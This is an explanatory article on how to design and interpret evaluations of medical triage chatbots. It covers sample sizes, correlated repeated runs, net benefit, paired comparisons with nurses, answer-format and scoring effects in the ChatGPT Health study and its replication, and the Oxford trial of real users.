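A chatbot that misses none of 30 emergencies could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of users have an emergency, testers would have to follow about 15,000 consecutive users to see that many. Drug researchers plan safety studies this way. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* was designed to include 1,250 patients taking the painkiller, so that seeing no liver problems would put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000.

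To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, testers need at least 300 emergencies with no misses. With one miss they need about 470, and with two about 630. A chatbot that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the allowed rate, would get through 300 without a miss only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer because a chatbot this good is more likely to pass it.

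Rarer errors need much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an AI model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which barely helps to tell the two models apart. To show that a chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, testers would need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss, or 150,000 consecutive users if 2% of them had emergencies.

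All this assumes that the testers score every reply correctly. If another language model does the scoring and wrongly marks 1% of good replies as misses, it will produce about three false misses in 300 emergencies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to adjust the pass mark for such errors.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

A chatbot can give different replies to the same question, so testers often run each vignette several times. The repeated runs show how consistent the chatbot is, but they aren't independent cases. A chatbot that misreads a vignette once will probably misread it again, and repeating a vignette about an asthma attack doesn't show how the chatbot handles strokes.

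The design effect measures how much information this costs. With *m* runs per vignette and a correlation ρ between the scores of runs on the same vignette,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the total number of replies by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. Each reply counts as an independent case when ρ is 0, because runs on the same vignette are then no more alike than runs on different ones. When ρ is 1, the runs on a vignette are either all right or all wrong, so repeating them adds no information.

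Suppose testers run 20 vignettes 10 times each, and ρ, the correlation between replies to the same vignette, is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 200 replies carry as much information as about 31 independent cases. If 90% of the replies are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 percentage points either side, compared with 4 if all 200 replies were treated as independent. Running the same 20 vignettes more times would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent cases cannot exceed 20 / 0.6, or about 33. Running 200 different vignettes once each would give 200 independent cases.

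*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 51.6% under-triage rate based on 64 replies, from 16 variations on each of four emergency vignettes. The results imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.62 between replies to the same vignette, so the 64 replies provide about as much information as six independent cases. The interval around the under-triage rate runs from roughly 12% to 91%, and even this is a rough guess because four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well. The researchers did allow for the repetition when they compared groups of patients.

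The same problem affects tests of language models in other fields. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now makes this correction, so testers have little reason to omit it.

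Writing more vignettes is a better use of effort than collecting repeated answers to the same ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 different vignettes. Pooling the results of all 15 chatbots would not give 15 independent answers per vignette, because the chatbots may well get the same vignettes wrong.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

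Net benefit puts the 18 emergencies caught in the 1,000-person example and the 196 needless trips to hospital on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it as a kind of profit, in which the true positives are income, the false positives are costs, and an exchange rate converts one into the other:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

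TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* people. The threshold *p* is the risk at which someone would want emergency care. A person who would go to hospital at a 1% risk of an emergency, but not below it, accepts 99 needless trips for each emergency caught, so a false positive counts 1/99 as much as a true positive.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 people with 20 emergencies. Sending nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

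| Threshold *p* | Needless trips accepted per emergency caught | Follow the chatbot | Send everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0178 | 0.0190 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0160 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0077 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0038 | −0.0889 |

At 1%, the chatbot does as much good as an adviser that found 16 of the 20 emergencies and sent nobody needlessly. At 0.1%, sending everyone is better, because someone so worried about an emergency shouldn't accept even two misses. At 10%, the chatbot's false alarms outweigh the emergencies it catches, so ignoring it would be better.

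The chatbot is the best choice for thresholds between 0.25% and 8.4%, which are the risks of an emergency among the people it reassured (2 in 786) and among those it flagged (18 in 214). Within that range, its answer shows whether a person's risk is above or below their threshold. Outside that range, its answer should not change what they do.

The range changes with prevalence. Among the 1,000 people of whom 200 have emergencies, 3% of those the chatbot reassures have one. For someone with a 1% threshold, following the chatbot now has a lower net benefit (0.178) than going to hospital regardless (0.192), although the chatbot's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Testers whose cases include far more emergencies than real users have should therefore calculate net benefit with the prevalence among those users.

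Vickers and colleagues advise researchers to agree on a reasonable range of thresholds first and then check whether the test performs best across it. Picking thresholds after seeing where a chatbot does well reverses this order. People's thresholds also differ. A parent with a sick baby may have a much lower one than somebody facing a large hospital bill. The formula leaves out effects on other people, such as the delay that 980 needless visits would cause for the 20 people who need care.

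They also argue that someone who must choose now should take the option with the higher net benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That is reasonable for a single decision, but the chatbot's lower limit of 0.25% is based on only two missed emergencies. If its sensitivity were 68%, the bottom of the interval, the limit would be 0.8%. A health service choosing for millions of people has good reason to collect more cases first.

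### Comparing the chatbot with clinicians

When a chatbot would replace a nurse, testing both on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between cases affect both and cancel out. For example, a chatbot and a nurse might each advise on the same 300 emergencies.

| | Nurse catches it | Nurse misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot catches it | 255 | 15 |
| Chatbot misses it | 9 | 21 |

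The chatbot catches 270 (90%) and the nurse 264 (88%). Only the 24 cases on which they differ separate them. If *x* is the number only the chatbot caught and *y* the number only the nurse caught, the interval for the difference in sensitivity is

(*x* − *y*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives a range from 1.2 points worse than the nurse to 5.2 points better. If the chatbot and the nurse had seen different sets of 300 emergencies, the range would be from 3 points worse to 7 points better.

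Neither interval shows that the chatbot is better, but it may only need to be nearly as good. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. With the two-point margin proposed for the chest pain trial, the chatbot passes on the paired cases, since 1.2 is less than 2, but fails on the separate ones.

Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence than showing non-inferiority, meaning that the chatbot is not worse by more than a set margin. If a chatbot caught 16 of 20 emergencies and a nurse caught 19 of the same 20, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant, yet the chatbot would have missed four times as many. Under *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, researchers who compare tests should therefore state their hypothesis in advance, and it can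 be a non-inferiority hypothesis.

Small margins need many cases. For an 80% chance of passing when the two advisers are equally good,

number of emergencies = 7.84 × share on which only one is right / margin²

The chatbot and the nurse differ on 8% of emergencies, so a two-point margin requires about 1,570 emergencies and a five-point margin about 250. The 300 emergencies in the example were enough for a two-point margin only because the chatbot happened to do better than the nurse. If 3% of the people in the chest pain trial had a serious illness, the trial would need about 52,000 participants to include 1,570 emergencies. The options are to pay for a very large trial, accept a wider margin, or use cases chosen in advance, which cost less but are further from real use.

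Studies that compare tests often leave out what readers need to check the comparison. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* found that only 9 of 100 such studies gave a table showing how the tests' results matched case by case. Testers should also use several nurses, since 300 answers from one nurse measure only that nurse's ability.

### Claims about particular groups

A chatbot that does well overall may still be unsafe for children, older people or rabbits. The rule of three applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. If a chatbot catches all 300 emergencies in a test but only 30 involve children, its miss rate for children could still be nearly 10%. If a veterinary test includes 10 rabbit emergencies and the chatbot catches them all, its miss rate for rabbits could be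 as high as 26%.

Comparing groups takes even more cases. If testers split a sample into two equal halves, the interval for the difference between the halves is about twice as wide as the interval for the whole sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 17.0% of replies for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that was not significant. They point out that the data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the study can't rule out a serious bias.

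Comparing many groups can also produce false findings. If testers run eight independent comparisons and no real difference exists in any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 34%. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose their eight comparisons in advance and used a stricter threshold for significance to account for the number. Only one comparison met that threshold. It found that on borderline cases, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance changed the advice more often.

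The researchers also give results by branch of medicine. The paper's supplementary tables show under-triage in 28 of 32 replies about lung problems, but all 32 concern one patient with asthma, described with and without test results. They warn against comparing branches on so few vignettes. A claim about lung problems would require cases from many different patients.

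## Putting questions to the chatbot and scoring the replies

Once testers have chosen their cases and written a plan, they put each case to the chatbot and decide whether its reply is right. How they do this can greatly change the score. In 2026, two research teams tested advice on the same 60 vignettes, and their figures for under-triaged emergencies ranged from 17% to 52%.

### What to fix and record

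| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product or raw model | A product adds instructions, safety features and sometimes memory of earlier chats to the model underneath |
| Version and test dates | Companies update products often, so a result may describe something users can no longer get |
| Hidden instructions | Text placed ahead of the user's message can change the advice |
| Settings | More or less reasoning before a reply can change it |
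| Web access | A chatbot that can search may find a published case and its answer |
| Exact wording of each message | Small changes can shift the advice |
| Form of the reply | A single letter and a free reply can give different scores |
| One message or a conversation | A chatbot that can't ask questions has to guess missing facts |
| Number of runs | Replies to the same message vary |
| Who scores, and by what rule | Scorers disagree about what a long reply recommends |

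Testers can use a product as its users do, or send messages straight to the model through an API, a connection meant for software. An API makes it easy to send thousands of messages and control the settings, but it leaves out whatever the company adds to the product.

Testers should also keep every raw reply. One of the two teams found that its software had misread replies with unusual formatting and recorded over-triage that hadn't happened.

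### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on its website from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. According to their log, it ran on gpt-5-mini. They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, with one version of each scenario giving only symptoms and history and the other adding measurements such as lab results. They sent each vignette in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Each of the 960 messages began a new conversation.

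Every message required ChatGPT Health to write an explanation of at most 150 words, choose one letter, and state its confidence as a percentage. The letters were A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), and D (go to the emergency room now). ChatGPT Health also had to use only the information given, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

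Half of the vignettes had two acceptable answers. On the other half, which had only one, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale.

| Right answer | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
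| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's abstract is easy to misread. It describes "the most dangerous failures" at the two extremes and then gives 35% and 48% in brackets, which look like failure rates but are the shares of correct answers. News reports made other mistakes. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that 64.8% of people at low risk were told to seek immediate care, but that figure includes anyone told to see a doctor in the next few weeks. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, from the newsletter You Can Know Things, said that the chatbot advised staying home in over half of the emergencies, but all 33 under-triaged replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

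The confidence percentages did not help identify errors. They averaged 79% for correct replies and 76% for wrong ones, and the small gap disappeared when the team compared replies to the same vignette.

### Two patients behind the 51.6%

The 64 emergency replies came from four vignettes that described only two patients, one having an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin.

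| Patient | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Without that patient, the under-triage rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%.

At the correlation of 0.62 estimated earlier, the 64 replies give only about as much information as six independent cases. Even at a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 12, and the interval around 51.6% would run from about 23% to 80%.

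One of the journal's reviewers raised the same concern, writing that because the 16 conditions barely changed most of the advice, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times." In response to an earlier question about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues had already added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency room in all 128 replies to these cases. Adding those replies to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither this rate nor the original one estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write.

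### A relative's remark and a crisis banner

In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice differed from the baseline in 32 of 240 replies (13.3%) when a friend or relative's remark played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without the remark. The team reports an odds ratio of 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

The advice changed four times as often, not 12 times, despite the published odds ratio of 11.7. The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is 4.5. The published figure is larger because it estimates the effect within a single vignette, and the advice was much easier to change in some vignettes than in others.

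The remark also did less harm than the number suggests. Only 21 of the 40 changes, counting those with and without the remark, were towards less urgent care, although eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* said the remark made less urgent advice much more likely. Nearly all the replies to these vignettes stayed at or above the lower acceptable level. The remark had no significant effect on under-triage in vignettes whose one right answer was care within 48 hours or sooner.

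ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to a US suicide and crisis helpline. The team tested it with 14 vignettes describing seven patients with suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and ran each vignette 16 times. The banner never appeared for 10 of the vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 replies to the symptoms-only version but in none when the message included normal lab results.

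The alerts are better described as inconsistent than as "inverted relative to clinical risk," the phrase Mount Sinai quoted from a senior author. They appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 to patients with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to the patient with the least severe thoughts. All 23 concerned one patient, and all 16 came from one version of another patient's case. This inconsistency is a serious fault in itself, since the helpline would have been useful to all seven patients.

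### The replication

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued that requiring chatbots to answer with a letter had caused much of the under-triage. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through APIs.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. In one part, they gave each of five models the same asthma case 50 times, requiring a single-letter answer in 25 runs and allowing a free-text reply in the other 25. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs (16%), Gemini 3 Flash in 6 (24%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. With free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care in every run of both formats.

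So forcing a model to answer with a letter can make it look much worse than its ordinary replies do, at least on one case. But when the team sent the original study's symptoms-only asthma message, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care under all 16 conditions, including those that required a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent on the original messages. With the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, it chose emergency care for all 8 messages without a reassuring remark but for only 1 of 8 with one.

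Their second study used the original 60 vignettes and six models, and separately varied the wording of the message and the form of the reply. To vary the wording, they rewrote each vignette as a patient might type it, keeping the facts the same.

| Message | Reply | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
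| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text did worse here, the reverse of the asthma result. Overall accuracy differed by less than six points between formats, but under-triage of emergencies tripled with free text. Only 4 of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, so that increase could have little effect on overall accuracy.

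The 50% figure is as fragile as the original 51.6%, since both come from the same two patients. With the patient's wording, nearly all of the rise from 21% to 50% came from two vignettes, ketoacidosis with symptoms only and asthma with measurements. The chatbot did badly in every format on asthma with symptoms only, giving emergency advice in just 4 of 12 runs with the original wording and with a letter.

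The free replies were also more cautious than the 50% suggests. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, they typically named the condition, told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now and be seen that day, and said to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The scorers had to pick the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice, so they often marked these replies as C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The scale has no level for same-day care, which would have separated these replies from advice to wait two days.

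The disagreement over whether such a reply is a miss is partly medical. Ramaswamy's team holds that ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. The physician who checked a sample of replies for the replication judged the same-day advice appropriate and safe. The conditional plan is defensible if the patient reads all of it, owns a meter and acts on the result, but someone who remembers only "get seen today" could wait too long.

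### Why the form of the reply matters

In the follow-up *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to three small models whose internal workings they could inspect. With messages in a patient's wording, the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, scored 17 points higher when it answered in free text than when it had to answer with a letter. The larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points higher with the letter, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with it, though the Qwen gap could easily be chance.

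The researchers then trained a simple classifier to pick out emergencies from a model's internal activity as it processed the vignette. The classifier ranked the emergency above the non-emergency in at least 95% of comparisons, whichever form of reply the model had to give. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. This suggests that the form of the reply affects how a model turns its information into an answer more than how it processes the case. The finding is a correlation in three small models, and larger commercial ones may differ.

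The team also tried all 23 other ways of matching the letters to the advice. On the smallest model, this raised accuracy on lettered answers to the free-text level. Testers who need a forced choice can do the same with little effort, since a model that changes its advice when the letters move is partly responding to the layout.

Hidden instructions matter too. Fraile Navarro's replication added a long instruction telling models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must be seen. With that instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the highest figure in the replication. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it. That was a single run, and the five-point difference is only three vignettes, but others can't repeat a test without a record of such choices.

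### Deciding what a reply advises

Software can score a single-letter answer, but a judge has to interpret free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges. In their first study, the judges were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the five models being tested. They agreed on 94.7% of the replies. High agreement shows that the judges applied the scoring rule in the same way, but the rule itself could still be bad.

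In the second study, the judges disagreed on 11.5% of replies. A physician who co-wrote the study checked a sample and read each of the 15 contested replies the same way as at least one judge. The physician disagreed more with the answer key. Their view of the right urgency matched the original study's accepted answers on fewer than half of those 15 replies, and they also disputed the emergency label for the asthma patient.

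Ramaswamy's team justified that label by the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak breathing test, which together indicate that the lungs are starting to fail. The symptoms-only version omits those results but keeps the label, so a chatbot had to reach the same answer without the strongest evidence for it. In the label's favor, three physicians on Ramaswamy's team rated all the vignettes independently and agreed very closely, while the replication has one dissenting physician. Both answer keys rely on doctors from the team that ran the study, so an outside panel would be more convincing than either.

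Human scorers also disagree with each other. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two physicians marked each reply out of 18 for its diagnosis and reasoning. Their agreement averaged 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well on whether the final diagnosis was right (0.61) and hardly at all on whether the reply had considered suitable alternatives (0.12). Some of the low agreement is due to the statistic, which falls when nearly every reply earns close to full marks. Still, scorers are likely to be more consistent if they answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply tells this person to go to an emergency department now.

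Many free-text replies don't settle the question. In the second study, by a rough keyword count, 60% of replies to the patient's wording gave advice that depended on facts the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. Scorers need a separate category for these replies, or they will mark unfinished conversations as right or wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the chatbot ask its questions, answering from a script written in advance, and scoring the advice it gives at the end. A script keeps the test repeatable, but it can't show what real users would leave out.

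### What each side has established

OpenAI made a similar objection to the original study. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics, and Pulse reported that the company also said it continuously updates the model. The objection to testing with a single message is fair, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health does better in conversation. In the randomised trial of 1,298 people, older models did much worse with real users than when researchers gave them the scenarios directly.

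Ramaswamy's team doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the replication, but reviewers had already asked for free replies before the paper appeared. The team answered that a forced choice makes scoring reproducible, acknowledged that it might suppress hedged advice, and confirmed that it had tried no other wording. It also argued that the error rates were probably a lower bound, because real users give less complete information than the vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that users also misreport symptoms and can answer questions, so nobody can predict whether real error rates would be higher or lower. Their argument is stronger, because changing the format raised under-triage in some of their own tests and lowered it in others.

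Ramaswamy's study established that ChatGPT Health, on three days in January, gave dangerous advice to a patient whose lab results showed ketoacidosis. In 5 of 16 replies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, sometimes after naming the condition. Requiring it to answer with a letter can't fully explain this, because the six models in the replication had the same instructions and chose the emergency room in all 12 runs of the basic version of that vignette. The cause could be the smaller model, something in the product, or the details that varied between conditions, though two of the five unsafe replies came when the vignette included no reassuring remark or obstacle to care.

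The replication showed that the format of the reply can raise or lower the measured rate of missed emergencies, but it didn't test ChatGPT Health. Its authors acknowledge that their tests compare separate replies, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. They later changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only".

They recommend comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic version of each emergency vignette, of which one in four was too low. The gap between 17% and 25% is much smaller than the gap between 17% and 52%, and four answers are far too few to measure it. A test could settle the matter by using ChatGPT Health itself, giving it dozens of different emergency cases, and collecting both kinds of reply.

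### The patient's sex, tone and language

The way a message describes the patient can also change the advice. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) sent three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's stated age and sex. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the emergency room.

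| Age | Gemini 3.5 Flash: men / women | Claude Sonnet 4.6: men / women | GPT-5.4-mini: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% / 0% | 97% / 7% | 67% / 7% |
| 38 | 33% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 93% / 73% |
| 65 | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

For young women, the models tended to suggest idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, which is more common in that group. They were more likely to suggest a possible tumour for young men. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes.

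Doctors can reasonably use sex to judge the likely cause, so a difference in advice isn't necessarily an error. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, since the pressure can permanently damage sight. But no clinicians judged the cases, so the experiment can't show whether the models gave women advice that wasn't urgent enough or men advice that was too urgent. Many of the replies that sent women to a doctor also recommended a prompt or urgent assessment, which the three options for action couldn't record. The pattern may not extend to other symptoms, such as chest pain.

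Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o rewrite cases to change or remove the patient's sex, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

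On the unchanged cases, GPT-4o matched the original majority verdict of three physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B by 16. The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across all four kinds of rewriting, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. The physicians' scores barely changed, partly because the team had selected cases on which they didn't change their minds. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by rewriting.

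Bazoge and colleagues found a smaller effect of language. They gave five models 180 vignettes in French and English, and four of the five scored higher in English, by 0.4 to 0.9 points out of 18. OpenAI's o3 did equally well in both. The gap was mostly in the reasoning, and only one model was significantly better at the final diagnosis in English. French is among the languages with the most training text, so these results may understate the problem for speakers of languages with less of it.

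Testers should therefore write each case in several ways that real users might, including in every language the chatbot will be used in, and report the results for each version. Clinicians should check the rewritten cases before testers send them to the chatbot. A physician who reviewed 60 vignettes rewritten by Fraile Navarro's team found that 8 no longer conveyed the same urgency as the originals, so a chatbot might have been right to change its advice on those.

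## Testing people who use the chatbot

Even when testers write each case in several styles, they decide which facts the chatbot receives. In real use, the person asking chooses those facts, interprets the reply and decides whether to follow it. The person may leave out an important fact, misunderstand good advice or ignore it, and may also avoid harm by ignoring bad advice. To test a claim that a chatbot helps people, testers should treat the person and the chatbot together as the index test and score what the person decides.

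Most users can't easily spot a wrong reply. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI voices in self-diagnosis, points out that they have no training in weighing one possible diagnosis against another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people typically used AI when they had symptoms but seeing a doctor didn't yet seem necessary or wasn't convenient. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares testing a chatbot alone with testing a drug in a test tube, since some drugs that work in a test tube fail in patients.

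### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested people and chatbots together in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the trial between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five actions for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists into one answer key.

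The team randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group. They chose one of the five actions and named every condition they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition it named was on the doctors' list, even if others were wrong.

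### Where the right answers got lost

The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model for each scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

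On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they had the whole scenario and in about 69 when a user described it. Fewer than 35 users in 100 named one at the end, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had answered.

Some of the drop from 95 to 69 happened because users left out symptoms. Different questions may also explain some of it. The researchers asked the models to name conditions, while a user might ask only what to do, which a chatbot can answer without naming a disease.

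The drop from 69% to under 35% happened when users read the replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The 35% figure describes users' final answers, though Salisbury presents it as how often chatbots arrive at the right diagnosis when they interact with real people. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as users listed one.

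The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named one, so at most about 48% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

### Choosing what to do

Choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition. Across all four groups, participants chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

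With 600 answers per group, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 5.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a chatbot could have helped or harmed by several points without the trial detecting it. The Oxford group's web summary of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* concludes that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment." The trial supports that conclusion for naming conditions but not for choosing an action.

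The chatbots were also less accurate at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Alone, they chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average, and Llama 3 did so in 48.8%, so a participant who always followed their advice would still have been wrong almost half the time. Users scored about 13 percentage points lower than the models on choosing an action and at least 60 points lower on naming a condition.

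### What people typed

Bean's team read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Two others focused too much on a minor phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". One gave a user in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

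In the most serious example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though the team treats the replies as inconsistent answers to nearly identical messages. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the other symptoms also fit meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

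Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Two seemed to trust the chatbot because it came across as human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back facts to test its suggestions. A few users noticed that the chatbot had misunderstood them and steered it back to a correct answer.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people takes time and money, so developers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested whether this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in plain language. Each chatbot had ten conversations with it about each scenario, 300 in all.

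The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulation was too optimistic, and it only weakly showed which scenarios cause trouble. For choosing an action, real people scored about two to three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios and has a wide interval, so the trial can't rule out a moderate relationship.

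In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trial in China that tested whether video tutorials of 30 seconds or less help people use a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. Evaluators scored how well each conversation showed that the patient understood their own health needs. In tests with simulated patients, the tutorials raised this score by 1.25 points. Among 2,113 real residents of towns and villages, they raised it by 0.61 points, from 2.34 to 2.95, which is about half the gain in the simulation.

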